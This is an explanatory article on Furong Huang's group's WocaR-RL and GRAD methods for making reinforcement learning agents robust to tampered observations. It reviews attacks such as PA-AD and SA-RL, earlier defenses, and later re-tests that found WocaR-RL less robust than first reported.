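# Furong Huang's defenses for reinforcement learning agents under attack: WocaR-RL and GRAD

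## How tampering with observations makes a trained agent fail

WocaR-RL and GRAD are two methods for training reinforcement learning agents that keep working when somebody tampers with what they observe or do. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Both methods come from the group of Furong Huang, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, and Yongyuan Liang is the first author of both papers. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced WocaR-RL at the NeurIPS conference. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced GRAD, which deals with tampering that changes only gradually from one step to the next. Huang is the last of four authors on the first paper and the seventh of eight on the second,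 which she wrote with collaborators including Tuomas Sandholm and Stephen McAleer of Carnegie Mellon University.

A reinforcement learning problem runs in steps. At each step the environment is in some state s (for a walking robot, the positions and speeds of its joints). The agent picks an action a, such as how hard to drive each motor. The environment then pays out a reward r, which is just a number, and moves to a new state. The rule by which the agent picks its action is its policy, written π, and in nearly everything below that rule is a neural network. Later rewards count for less: a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, shrinks a reward t steps ahead to γᵗ of its size. The value of a state is the discounted total that an agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy:

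V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from s

The action value Q(s, a) is the same total for an agent that takes action a first and follows its policy from then on.

Two training algorithms recur in this work. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy network directly to make actions that turned out well more probable, and limits each update so that the new policy stays close to the old one. A Deep Q-Network (DQN) learns Q with a neural network and takes the action with the highest value. Researchers usually test PPO on MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which bodies such as the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and Halfcheetah, and the four-legged Ant learn to move forward. They test DQN on Atari video games such as Pong, where the agent sees the screen's pixels and chooses among a few joystick moves.

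### The observation attack

An observation attack leaves the environment alone and changes only what the agent sees of it. When the true state is s, the attacker passes the agent a false one, s̃, which has to lie close by:

‖s̃ − s‖ ≤ ε

The agent then acts on s̃, while the reward and the next state depend on the true s and the action taken. The attack budget ε applies separately at each step. In most experiments, the attacker can change each number in the observation by at most ε. The attack happens at test time, after training, when the policy no longer changes. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalized this setting and gives the example of a car that plans its route by GPS. The coordinates may be off by a few metres, but this error doesn't change the actual position of a nearby wall.

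Tampering with observations can wipe out an agent's entire reward. Liang and colleagues report that an ordinary PPO agent on Halfcheetah earns 7117 per episode when nobody interferes (its natural reward) and −356 under an attack called PA-AD with a budget of 0.15. Random noise of the same size only lowers the reward to 5486, so the choice of error matters far more than its size. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, drove the same kind of agent to −660 with their own attack, which made the robot run backwards, whereas older attacks had brought it to a standstill.

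Agents that play from pixels are, if anything, easier to break. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), the ICLR 2022 paper that introduced PA-AD, describes a DQN agent that won every game of Pong 21 to 0 but lost every game by the same score when attacked. The attack could change each pixel by at most 0.0002, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. One brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image is about twenty times larger. No screen could display so small a change, so an attacker would have to alter the numbers on their way into the network.

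Sandy Huang (not Furong Huang) and others demonstrated this weakness systematically in 2017, and it persists. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) found no defense that works everywhere, and some of the input filters they tested did more harm than the attacks.

### A jumpy network and a risky route

Neural networks that classify images are also vulnerable to tiny changes in their inputs, but an agent's errors compound. A wrong action puts the agent in a new state, where the attacker can tamper with its observations again. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this theme through the literature.

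In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues distinguished two sources of weakness in a trained agent. The network's output may change sharply when its input barely changes, and the policy may take the agent so close to danger that even a small error has serious consequences.

The WocaR-RL paper illustrates the point with a "go-home" task, in which an agent has to walk home past some rocks and a bomb. Two policies, one green and one red, both get home without hitting a rock, so their natural rewards are similar. But the green route stays well away from the bomb, while the red route passes right beside it. Suppose both networks are so steady that tampering shifts the chosen direction by only a few degrees. That shift is harmless on the green route but can lead the agent to the bomb on the red route.

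Zhang and colleagues built a small grid world to test whether a bad route alone can make an agent fail. The agent has no neural network, only an exact table of what to do in each cell, and the attacker may report any of the four neighbouring cells in place of the true one. Without an attack, the agent reaches its target and collects its reward. Under attack, it repeatedly steps into a trap and never reaches the target. Smoothing a network cannot fix this, because the agent doesn't have one. A planning program computed a policy that took past observations into account, and this policy almost cancelled the attack.

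In an ordinary problem, some fixed policy is best from every state at once. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that this is no longer guaranteed for policies without memory when observations are under attack, because doing better in one state can mean doing worse in another. In their three-state example, the policy that is optimal without an attack earns nothing under attack, while a policy that picks actions at random is unaffected and still earns something. Making a policy more robust can therefore lower its reward when there is no attack, even if the network is perfect.

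### Steadying the network: SA-PPO and RADIAL

Training on attacked inputs works for image classifiers, but it went badly when Zhang and colleagues tried it on reinforcement learning agents. A PPO agent on Hopper that was attacked at every training step finished with a natural reward of about 6, compared with 3168 for an ordinary agent. Attacking half of the steps gave 174. If the training attack is too strong, the task becomes unsolvable and the agent has nothing to learn from, but it also learns little from an attack that is too weak.

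Their alternative, SA-PPO, goes after the network. For each state the agent visits, SA-PPO looks for the false observation within the budget that changes the policy's output the most, and adds the size of that change to the training loss:

penalty = Σ over visited states s of max D(π(s), π(s̃)), with ‖s̃ − s‖ ≤ ε

where D measures how far apart two distributions over actions are. Finding the exact maximum for a neural network is hard. SA-PPO can use convex relaxation instead, a technique that computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a network's output over a whole range of inputs. Pushing down the upper bound then pushes down the true maximum with it.

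A theorem supports this idea by bounding the value a policy can lose to the best possible attacker. The loss is at most α times the largest shift in the policy's action probabilities, where α = 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] times the largest possible reward in one step. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward. But every value lies between −100 and +100 times that reward, so no policy can lose more than 200 times it. The bound is therefore informative only when tampering shifts the action probabilities by less than about one percentage point. The theorem gives a good reason to want a smooth policy, but it guarantees little about how much reward that policy will earn.

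RADIAL, introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), makes heavier use of the same kind of bounds. In its DQN version, the bounds give each action a range of Q values that the network could produce under attack. If the chosen action's range lies wholly above the others, no attack within the budget can change the agent's choice in that state. The training loss penalizes overlap between ranges, and more heavily when the rival action is much worse. Confusing two equally good actions does no harm, so overlap between their ranges adds almost nothing to the loss. The PPO version computes a worst-case loss, as if the attacker had pushed every good action down to its lowest guaranteed probability and every bad action up to its highest.

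Both methods help, but they lower the agent's natural reward, which is what it earns when not under attack. On Halfcheetah, SA-PPO earns a reward of 2512 under PA-AD, where the ordinary agent falls below zero, but its natural reward is 3632, about half of the ordinary agent's. On Hopper, Zhang and colleagues raised the penalty step by step but never matched the robustness of agents trained against a learned attacker, and at the strongest setting the natural reward fell to 1436.

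Neither SA-PPO nor RADIAL accounts for where an error leads. SA-PPO penalizes a change in the agent's behavior equally whether the agent is beside the bomb or in an open field. RADIAL does weigh actions by their Q values, but these are ordinary Q values, which assume that the attack stops after the current step. An action can therefore look safe and still take the agent somewhere it is very vulnerable. This is Liang and colleagues' main criticism of both methods in the WocaR-RL paper, and the results on Ant support it for SA-PPO, whose agent earns 4292 without an attack and −1296 under PA-AD.

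### Training against an attacker: ATLA, PA-AD and PA-ATLA

To take the route into account, a training method needs to estimate how much reward the agent would lose over a whole episode to a strong attacker. The reward that remains under the best attacker within the budget is the policy's worst-attack value. When the agent's policy is fixed, finding the most damaging attacker is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker observes the state, chooses a false observation as its action, and receives the agent's reward with the sign flipped.

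Zhang and colleagues used this both as an attack, which later papers call SA-RL, and as a defense, ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries). ATLA trains the attacker against a fixed agent, then the agent against a fixed attacker, and repeats. Because memory had helped in the grid world, they also gave some of their agents a recurrent network, which carries information from earlier steps.

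The results on Ant are the best evidence that both weaknesses matter. Under the worst of the attacks in that paper, an ATLA agent earned a reward of 33 without memory and 716 with it. Adding an SA-PPO-style smoothness penalty to the agent with memory raised its reward to 3765, compared with 2511 for SA-PPO alone.

SA-RL's attacker is hard to train because it has to output a complete false observation at every step, which is 111 numbers on Ant and an entire image on Atari. Sun and colleagues found that SA-RL, given as many training steps as their own method, hardly learned to lower the Atari agents' performance.

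PA-AD gets around this by splitting the work in two. A false observation matters only through the action the agent takes in response, so feeding the agent s̃ in state s is the same as swapping its policy for another one in that state. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, therefore chooses the direction in which to push the policy. An "actor", which does no learning, then searches within the budget for the false observation that pushes the policy as far in that direction as possible. Against a DQN agent, the director chooses a joystick move, and the actor looks for an image that leads the agent to make it. On the MuJoCo tasks, the director chooses a target action, and the actor finds the observation that brings the agent's output closest to it.

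The director now has only as many options as the agent has actions, at most 18 in an Atari game. It can still plan ahead, accepting a harmless-looking move now if that leads the agent towards a trap later, whereas a short-sighted attacker makes the current move as bad as it can.

Sun and colleagues proved that dividing the work between a director and an actor does not weaken the best possible attack. Some best possible attack always pushes the policy as far as it can go in some direction, so a perfect director and a perfect actor together make a perfect attacker. In practice, the actor solves its search only approximately, and nothing ensures that the director finds the best plan.

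PA-AD also requires access to the agent's network internals, while SA-RL requires only observing the agent run. Later papers call PA-AD the "strongest attack", which is true on most tasks but not all. Against ordinary PPO agents, PA-AD leaves the agent with a lower reward than SA-RL does on Hopper (160 against 636), Walker2d (804 against 1086) and Ant (−2580 against −872). SA-RL does more damage on Halfcheetah, where the reward is −660 against −356 under PA-AD.

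PA-ATLA, which uses PA-AD as the attacker in ATLA training, was the strongest defense before WocaR-RL. On Ant, a PA-ATLA agent scored 2986 under PA-AD, which had cut the best ATLA agent to 220. On Hopper, the PA-ATLA agent scored 2521 under PA-AD, the attack it had trained against, but only 1529 under SA-RL, where the ATLA agent scored 1772. Training against one attack can thus make an agent robust to that attack without making it equally robust to others.

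Training an attacker as well as the agent also takes more steps and time, because the attacker learns from its own runs in the environment. In the comparison by Liang and colleagues, ATLA and PA-ATLA each needed 5 million steps and more than five hours of training on Hopper, while SA-PPO needed 2 million steps and three hours. Even then, the attacker may not learn the strongest attack, in which case the agent looks safer in training than it is.

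## Estimating the worst case without training an attacker

Unlike ATLA and PA-ATLA, WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning) does not train an attacker. Liang and colleagues rely, as PA-AD does, on the fact that a false observation does damage only through the action it causes. At each step, WocaR-RL therefore computes which actions an attacker could cause and assumes the agent will take the worst one.

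### The actions an attacker can induce

The set of actions that an attacker can induce in state s is

A_adv(s, π) = { a : π(s̃) = a for some s̃ with ‖s̃ − s‖ ≤ ε }

Here π is the policy as it runs after training, without PPO's exploration randomness, so each observation leads to exactly one action. The set is larger where a small change in the input can change the network's output more.

Reinforcement learning usually estimates action values by recursion. The value of taking action a in state s is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever the policy does next, Q(s, a) = E[ r + γQ(s′, π(s′)) ], where s′ is the next state. A Bellman operator takes any table of guesses for Q, computes the right-hand side, and returns the result as a new table. The worst-attack Bellman operator, written T here, replaces the policy's next action with the worst one that an attacker could induce:

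(TQ)(s, a) = E[ r + γ · min Q(s′, a′) ], with a′ in A_adv(s′, π)

The operator takes the first action a as given, and the attack begins at the next state, s′. If the attacker can already tamper at s, finding the worst-attack value of s requires another minimum over the actions in A_adv(s, π).

An invented example shows how much depends on the set. An agent earns a reward of 1 for a step and reaches a junction where going straight is worth 10, going left 2 and going right −50. The discount factor is 0.9, and the policy goes straight. The number that training should move Q(s, a) towards, called the target, is then:

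- 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 in ordinary training
- 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 if an attacker can induce only straight or left
- 1 + 0.9 × (−50) = −44 if a loose calculation wrongly counts right as reachable

### Why the recursion settles on the worst-attack value

Theorem 4.2 of the WocaR-RL paper has two parts. The first is that T is a contraction, meaning it brings any two tables of guesses closer together. Suppose two tables differ by at most d in every entry. Their minimums over the same set of actions can't differ by more than d either. The identical rewards cancel out, and the discount factor shrinks the remaining difference to at most γd. With γ = 0.9, applying the operator 44 times cuts any initial error to under 1% of its size. With γ = 0.99, it takes 459 applications. The process converges to the same table from any starting guesses, and that table is the operator's only fixed point.

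Second, this fixed point is the worst-attack action value. The attack budget resets at each step, so the attacker's choice in one state never limits its choices in another. An attacker is therefore permitted to induce the worst reachable action in every state, and no other permitted attacker can do more damage. The action values under this attacker satisfy the recursion exactly, and since only one table of values can do so, they are the fixed point.

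The argument depends on that freedom of choice, because if each change had to stay close to the one before, the reachable set would vary with the previous change as well as the state. *TCRL* (2026) adapts the operator to attacks with this restriction and replaces the reward with a safety cost. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reuses the contraction argument for a softer operator that blends the worst-case value with a milder one.

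Zhang and colleagues had proved a similar theorem in 2020, but their operator is harder to use in training. It minimizes over the possible false observations in the current state, and comparing them requires averaging over all the next states that each could lead to, which takes a model of the environment. WocaR-RL takes its minimum one step later, at a next state that the agent has already reached, so one recorded step gives an unbiased sample of the right-hand side.

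### Bounding what the network can do

Nobody can list every output of a large neural network over a range of inputs, so WocaR-RL uses convex relaxation to compute a set that is certain to contain A_adv but may be larger. The form of convex relaxation that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which gives each input number a range, ε to either side of its true value, and passes these ranges through the network layer by layer.

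The ranges are too wide because interval propagation doesn't track which quantities vary together. For example, a network might copy its input x into two units and subtract one from the other, so that its output is always 0. If x can lie anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1, interval propagation treats the two copies as independent and gives an output range of −0.2 to 0.2. Liang and colleagues say in their appendix on the method that they add a backward pass from the software library auto_LiRPA, which traces the outputs back to the inputs they share and gives tighter ranges.

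For a robot with continuous controls, the result is a range of settings for each motor. Together, these ranges can include combinations that no single false observation would produce, such as every motor at its worst setting at once. For an Atari agent, the bounds give each joystick move a lowest and a highest possible score. A move stays in the set if its highest score exceeds the lowest score of every other move.

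Adding actions to a set can't raise its minimum, so the fixed point computed with the larger set is at or below the true worst-attack value. This is why Liang and colleagues call it a lower bound. If the relaxation's extra actions lower the minimum by at most δ in any state, the fixed point can be too low by up to γδ/(1−γ), which is 99δ when γ = 0.99. A valid bound can therefore be too pessimistic to be much use, and Liang and colleagues name tighter relaxation as one way to improve the method.

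### Training a critic on attacks that never happen

No real task is small enough for a table of values, so WocaR-RL trains a neural network, the worst-attack critic, to approximate the fixed point. Call its output Q_w. For each of N recorded steps, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and a next state, the critic's target and loss are:

y = r + γ · min Q_w(s′, â), with â in the computed set for s′

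L_est = average of (y − Q_w(s, a))²

WocaR-RL needs fewer samples than ATLA, whose attacker has to carry out its attacks in the environment to learn their effects. In WocaR-RL, the attack at s′ is only hypothetical, and the critic estimates where it would lead. WocaR-RL can also reuse old steps after the policy changes, because it can recompute the reachable actions for the current policy at any stored state.

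When the agent chooses among a few joystick moves, WocaR-RL finds the minimum by comparing their Q_w values. When the controls are continuous, it searches the box by gradient descent, adjusting the action in 50 small steps to lower Q_w. This search takes 18% of the training time.

### Steering the policy

The critic only measures how bad things could get. To improve the policy, WocaR-RL adds a second loss, which rewards the policy for giving high probability to actions with high worst-attack values:

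L_wst = − average over states s of Σ π(a|s) · Q_w(s, a), summed over actions a

Suppose the agent in the junction example could take a detour worth 9 without an attack and 7 under the worst one. Heading for the junction is worth 10 without an attack and 2.8 under the worst one, so an ordinary agent prefers the junction. If the worst-attack value is added with weight κ, the agent prefers the detour when 9 + 7κ exceeds 10 + 2.8κ, or when κ is above about 0.24. This is how WocaR-RL can learn to stay away from the bomb in the go-home task, which it would not learn from any amount of smoothing.

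The third loss does smooth the network, much as SA-PPO does, but it weights each state by how much the choice of action matters there:

L_reg = average over states s of w(s) · max D(π(s), π(s̃)), with ‖s̃ − s‖ ≤ ε

w(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), over all actions a

These are ordinary Q values. The junction, with values from 10 down to −50, has a weight of 60. A state whose three actions are worth 10, 9 and 8 has a weight of 2, so the same change in the policy counts thirty times as much at the junction. When Liang and colleagues checked the idea on Pong, the state with the highest weight among many sampled had the ball close to the agent's paddle.

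The full loss for the policy adds the two new terms to the loss of the underlying algorithm, L_RL:

L = L_RL + κ_wst · L_wst + κ_reg · L_reg

The critic trains alongside the policy on its own loss, L_est. With κ_wst near zero, the method is close to ordinary training apart from the smoothing. Raising κ_wst increases reward under attack but lowers natural reward.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, later supplied a reason for using both terms together. They proved that the gap between a policy's natural return and its return under the worst attack is at most

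−(1/(1−γ)) · E[A_w] + 2α · E[D], where α = 2R_max/(1−γ)²

A_w is the worst-attack advantage, meaning the worst-attack value of an action minus that of the state, and D is the shift in action probabilities that the worst attacker causes. R_max is the largest possible reward in one step. Training on L_wst pushes down the first term, and smoothing pushes down the second. Without smoothing, the second term can swamp any gain in the first, since 2α is 40,000 times the largest reward when γ = 0.99. That also makes the theorem about as weak a guarantee of reward as the one behind SA-PPO. (The same paper corrects SA-PPO's constant, which should be 20,000 times the largest reward at this γ and not about 19,800.)

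### The PPO and DQN versions

PPO reinforces actions according to their advantage, an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the policy's average. WocaR-PPO adds κ_wst · Q_w(s, a) to this advantage without changing the rest of PPO's update rule. PPO has no ordinary Q network for computing the weight w(s), so WocaR-PPO uses the ordinary value of the state minus the lowest Q_w of any action. Liang and colleagues increased κ_wst from 0 to 0.8 linearly on Hopper, Walker2d and Halfcheetah, and from 0 to 0.5 exponentially on Ant. The objective in their pseudocode lacks the minus sign needed for minimization, so implementing it as written would train the agent to do badly.

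DQN has no separate policy network, so WocaR-DQN trains three Q networks. One learns ordinary action values, and another is the worst-attack critic. The third, the robust network Q_r, chooses the agent's actions, and its training target mixes the values from the other two. Because Q_r must withstand tampering, WocaR-DQN computes the output bounds and the smoothing penalty for it.

The printed formula for this mixture looks wrong. It multiplies the ordinary value by κ_wst and the worst-attack value by 1 − κ_wst. But Liang and colleagues set κ_wst to 0 for the first 2 million steps and then raised it to 0.5 over the next 4 million. Read literally, the formula would train Q_r purely on worst-attack values at the start, when the critic has learned next to nothing, and bring in ordinary values later. Everywhere else in the paper, κ_wst is the weight of the worst case, and the text calls its schedule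 an increasing one. The intended target is almost certainly

r + γ · max over a′ of [ (1 − κ_wst) · Q(s′, a′) + κ_wst · Q_w(s′, a′) ]

where Q comes from a slowly updated copy of the ordinary network. At κ_wst = 0.5 the two versions coincide, so the mistake would change the course of training but not the mixture it ends with.

### Whether the estimate is really a lower bound

Liang and colleagues argue that their estimate is a better guide to robustness than a learned attacker, because a lower bound does not overestimate the agent's worst-case performance. This reasoning is correct for the exact fixed point, but the guarantee extends to a trained agent only if the set contains every reachable action, the search finds the true minimum over that set, and the critic does not overestimate the fixed point.

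The critic is the least reliable part of the method. The theorem covers an operator that updates every entry of a table exactly, but the critic is a neural network trained on a limited number of steps. In both versions those steps come from runs without an attacker, so the critic has to extrapolate to states that an attacker would steer the agent into but the agent seldom reaches by itself. Its estimates for those states can as easily be too high as too low.

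The minimum is exact for Atari's joystick moves, but gradient descent can get stuck before it reaches the lowest value in the box. The value it returns is then too high, which can make the agent look safer than it is.

The paper is inconsistent about how to compute the set of reachable actions. Appendix C.1 describes interval propagation with the backward pass, but Appendix D.1.1, on the PPO experiments, describes computing the bounds with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD searches step by step, returning to the permitted range whenever it strays outside. It finds some of the reachable actions and can miss others. In the junction example, missing "left" would put the target back at 10 when the correct number is 2.8.

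Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, examined the original code while writing their own version of the PPO method. They found that the code does compute the action bounds by interval propagation and uses 50-step PGD to search for the minimum within those bounds. The sentence in D.1.1 is therefore probably a mistake.

A more serious problem, reported by Andam and colleagues, is that the code computes the bounds for a perturbation of 0.01 in every environment, while the attackers in the MuJoCo tests had budgets of 0.05 to 0.15. The box is guaranteed to contain only the actions that an attacker could induce with a perturbation of up to 0.01. Because interval bounds are loose, it may also contain many of the actions that an attacker with a budget 5 to 15 times larger could induce, but this is not guaranteed. If the published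 PPO agents were trained with this code, their critics were not estimating a lower bound for the attacks they later faced, even in principle.

Andam and colleagues also found that the released code leaves out the state importance weights. Liang and colleagues report experiments with and without these weights, so at least some of their results may come from a different version of the code.

The evidence that the estimate works is that, during training on Walker2d and Ant, the critic's estimate followed the same trend as the agent's actual reward under the strongest attacks. But the training code rescales rewards, so the two are on different scales, and comparing them can't show whether the estimate lies below the true worst case. Even a common scale wouldn't show this, because a stronger attacker might reduce the actual reward further. The shared trend does support using the critic as a training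 signal, since that requires it to rank actions sensibly but not to provide a bound on the reward.

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews methods that certify, after training, a lower bound on a policy's performance. Most of those that certify total reward add random noise to every observation before the agent acts on it. When the noise is large compared with the attack, tampering can only slightly change the distribution of what the agent sees, which limits how much reward any attacker can remove. Running many noisy episodes then gives a lower bound on the expected reward under attack, at a stated level of statistical confidence. The guarantee covers only the agent that acts on noisy observations. In Li and colleagues' version, the attacker also has a single budget for the whole episode,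 which makes it much weaker than one that gets a fresh ε at every step.

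## What WocaR-RL gained, and how it fared in later tests

Liang and colleagues tested the PPO version of WocaR-RL on four MuJoCo tasks (Hopper, Walker2d, Halfcheetah and Ant) and the DQN version on four Atari games (Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner). Under PA-AD, which was the strongest attack they used on most tasks, WocaR-RL earned more reward than every other method they compared on all eight tasks. Later tests by other researchers were much less favorable, and WocaR-RL came last of six methods in the harshest of them.

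### The 2022 tests

Each MuJoCo agent faced five attacks. One adds random noise. MAD (maximal action difference) picks the false observation that changes the policy's output the most. Robust Sarsa (RS) trains a network to estimate action values, then looks for an observation that leads the agent to a low-valued action. The other two are the learned attackers SA-RL and PA-AD. For each of these two, Liang and colleagues trained 100 attackers and reported the agent's lowest reward against any of them. For RS, they trained 30 value networks.

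The Atari agents faced three attacks: PGD, MinBest and PA-AD. PGD uses ten small steps to push the agent off its preferred action, while MinBest uses a single step.

Training the same method twice can produce very different agents, so Liang and colleagues reported an agent of middling performance out of 30. Each MuJoCo score is an average over 50 episodes, and the spread printed next to it shows how much those episodes varied. The spread gives little indication of how another training run would turn out.

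Under PA-AD, WocaR-RL and the strongest earlier defense, PA-ATLA, earned:

| Task | Attack budget | PA-ATLA | WocaR-RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 2248 | 2722 | 21% |
| Halfcheetah | 0.15 | 3840 | 4269 | 11% |
| Ant | 0.15 | 2986 | 3164 | 6% |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 2521 | 2579 | 2% |

The paper's introduction reports 20% more worst-case reward than PA-ATLA, but that is the Walker2d result, the largest of the four gains. The gain on Hopper is 58 points, while the standard deviation between episodes is over 200, so it is very weak evidence of an improvement.

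On Hopper, the SA-RL attack does more damage than PA-AD to both the WocaR-RL and PA-ATLA agents. Under SA-RL, WocaR-RL earned a reward of 2390, 56% more than PA-ATLA's 1529. WocaR-RL trains without an attacker, so it can't overfit to one as PA-ATLA can. This difference may also show in the agents' gaits on Walker2d, where the PA-ATLA agent learned to hop on one leg and the WocaR-RL agent learned to keep its body low.

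On Atari, the paper highlights a 539% gain over RADIAL on RoadRunner. Under PA-AD, with a budget of three brightness steps per pixel, WocaR-RL scored 8239 and RADIAL scored 1290. RADIAL is a weak baseline here because SA-DQN, the DQN version of SA-PPO, scored 5516, so WocaR-RL's gain over the best competing method was 49%. Scores also varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of 2766 for WocaR-RL and 4684 for SA-DQN. Without an attack, WocaR-RL scored 44156, so the attack still removed about four fifths of its reward. With a budget of one brightness step, the three methods scored similarly, with 38954 for WocaR-RL, 38432 for SA-DQN and 36310 for RADIAL.

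WocaR-RL makes a similar gain on BankHeist under the larger budget (754 against RADIAL's 508), while the methods' scores differ by one or two points on Pong and Freeway. PA-ATLA has no DQN version, so Liang and colleagues compared it with WocaR-RL on BankHeist using A2C, another algorithm that trains the policy directly. WocaR-RL scored 879 and PA-ATLA 757.

### Cost, and which parts matter

On Hopper, WocaR-RL trained in 2.3 hours and 2 million steps, compared with 5.2 hours and 5 million steps for PA-ATLA. The reduction on Ant was proportionally smaller, from 12.3 hours and 10 million steps to 8.7 hours and 7.5 million. The appendix text gives 4 hours for Ant, which contradicts the appendix's table. On Atari, WocaR-RL took 18 hours, about as long as RADIAL (17 hours) and about half as long as SA-DQN (35 hours).

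When Liang and colleagues stopped training PA-ATLA after as many steps as WocaR-RL had used, PA-ATLA's score on Ant under PA-AD fell from 2986 to 1765, so WocaR-RL's lead grew from 6% to 79%. The case for WocaR-RL is therefore stronger when training steps are limited. The comparison also gives reason to distrust small leads. On Walker2d, the older ATLA method scored 1544 after the shorter training and 1224 after the full training, a 26% difference that is larger than any of the gains in the table above.

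Andam and colleagues, who examined the original code, later timed their own versions of these methods on Halfcheetah. WocaR-RL took 46% less time than PA-ATLA, which agrees with the original claim. It took about as long as ATLA and 14% longer than SA-PPO. In the original timings on Hopper, WocaR-RL was faster than SA-PPO for the same number of steps. That original result is odd because WocaR-RL smooths the network, as SA-PPO does, and also has an extra critic to train.

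To test which parts of the method matter, Liang and colleagues removed them one at a time. Without the state importance weights, agents earned less under attack on all four MuJoCo tasks, and adding the weights to SA-PPO made it more robust. Removing the smoothing loss also hurt performance. On Hopper, though, WocaR-RL without smoothing still did better than ATLA and PA-ATLA with smoothing, which suggests that the worst-attack critic accounts for much of the gain.

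Some of the difference between WocaR-RL and SA-PPO could come from memory, if WocaR-RL agents had it and SA-PPO agents did not. The appendix says that the WocaR-RL agents use an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, "as in vanilla PPO agents", but it describes the vanilla PPO agents as plain networks, which have no memory. In earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, memory had made ATLA agents much more robust on Ant.

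### Two less favorable re-tests

Two teams have since retrained WocaR-RL and attacked it again. Both were proposing rival methods, and both found their own to be the most robust. The table gives the lowest reward that WocaR-RL earned under any attack in each paper:

| Task | Liang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Andam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2390 | 1171 | 596 |
| Walker2d | 2722 | 1064 | 185 |
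| Halfcheetah | 4269 | 2270 | −89 |
| Ant | 3164 | 1830 | not tested |

The first re-test is by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, which extends an ICML 2024 paper. They trained 17 agents with each method, using the official code with some adjustments. They chose the median agent by its natural reward and its reward under the attacks that need less computation, then ran SA-RL and PA-AD only on that agent.

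WocaR-RL's worst scores were 42% to 61% lower than in the original paper. It still beat SA-PPO and RADIAL on Walker2d and Halfcheetah, but came second to SA-PPO on Hopper and last of the three on Ant. The comparison did not include PA-ATLA. None of the agents had memory, which may explain part of the drop.

Li and colleagues' own method, CAR-PPO, gives more weight in training to the samples with the largest loss under attack. Its worst score on Walker2d was 4303, about four times WocaR-RL's 1064, but this result depends heavily on a setting that controls the weighting. That score came with the setting at 100. At 10 and 1000, the agent scored 1098 and 1362, close to WocaR-RL. On Halfcheetah, CAR-PPO beat WocaR-RL at all three settings.

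For Atari, Li and colleagues wrote their own version of WocaR-DQN and trained every agent for an attack budget of one brightness step. At that budget, WocaR-RL did well, scoring 45636 on RoadRunner under both PGD and MinBest. With three brightness steps, its score under PGD fell to 19386, while RADIAL scored 42162. WocaR-RL did better on Pong, scoring 20.9 out of 21 under MinBest with five brightness steps, while RADIAL scored 4.9. These tests did not include PA-AD, the attack under which WocaR-RL had shown its largest gains.

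Li and colleagues also found that WocaR-RL's training was unstable. On BankHeist, its reward declined during training, with and without attacks. They conjecture that the worst-attack critic is inaccurate in some states and that small training batches make this worse. Another possible cause is the loose bounds from low-compute convex relaxation, but Li and colleagues' own method and RADIAL use these too. No experiment distinguished between these explanations.

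### What 2,328 attackers found

A learned attacker will be weak if it has bad settings for things like how fast its networks learn and how much it explores. Andam and colleagues therefore trained 2,328 attackers against each agent: 1,296 with PA-AD, 600 with SA-RL and 432 with RS.

They also checked whether the best settings for attacking one agent work on another. They trained PA-AD attackers with 432 combinations of settings against six kinds of agent, and picked out the 5% that did the most damage to each. These sets had little overlap, so a tester who tunes an attacker on one defense and reuses its settings on the other defenses will tend to overrate them. Liang and colleagues did search for SA-RL settings separately for each agent, but with far fewer attackers.

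Testing with more attackers also changed which attack looked strongest. Across six methods and three tasks, RS did the most damage in ten of 18 cases, SA-RL in seven and PA-AD in only one. In the original tests, RS was never the most damaging attack on any defended agent. Under RS on Hopper, WocaR-RL earned 3277 in the original tests, 1171 in Li and colleagues' version and 596 in Andam and colleagues'.

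Rankings also depend on how rewards are summarized. Andam and colleagues compared five agents by their average and median rewards over 432 attackers. An agent that failed catastrophically against a few attackers scored higher on both measures than one that never did, so the researchers ranked methods by their lowest reward instead.

On that ranking, WocaR-RL came last on all three tasks. Its worst score on Halfcheetah was −89, compared with 3796 for SA-PPO and 4028 for RADIAL. On the other two tasks, some methods scored almost as low as WocaR-RL. PA-ATLA scored 615 on Hopper against WocaR-RL's 596, and ATLA scored 222 on Walker2d against 185. Andam and colleagues' own method, Advis, which estimates the reward under attack by reweighting ordinary training runs, scored 4111 on Halfcheetah, 1569 on Hopper and 2155 on Walker2d.

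However, these numbers may not describe the full WocaR-RL method, which has smoothing as one of its three parts. Andam and colleagues write that they tested each method's contribution in isolation, without adding SA-PPO's smoothing loss to the others. Their pseudocode for WocaR-RL includes smoothing and needs two robustness weights, but the list of settings they searched has only one for the method. Their timings also suggest that smoothing was left out. Computing network bounds took 0.60 units of time for SA-PPO and only 0.01 for WocaR-RL, about what one would expect if WocaR-RL needed bounds only for its critic.

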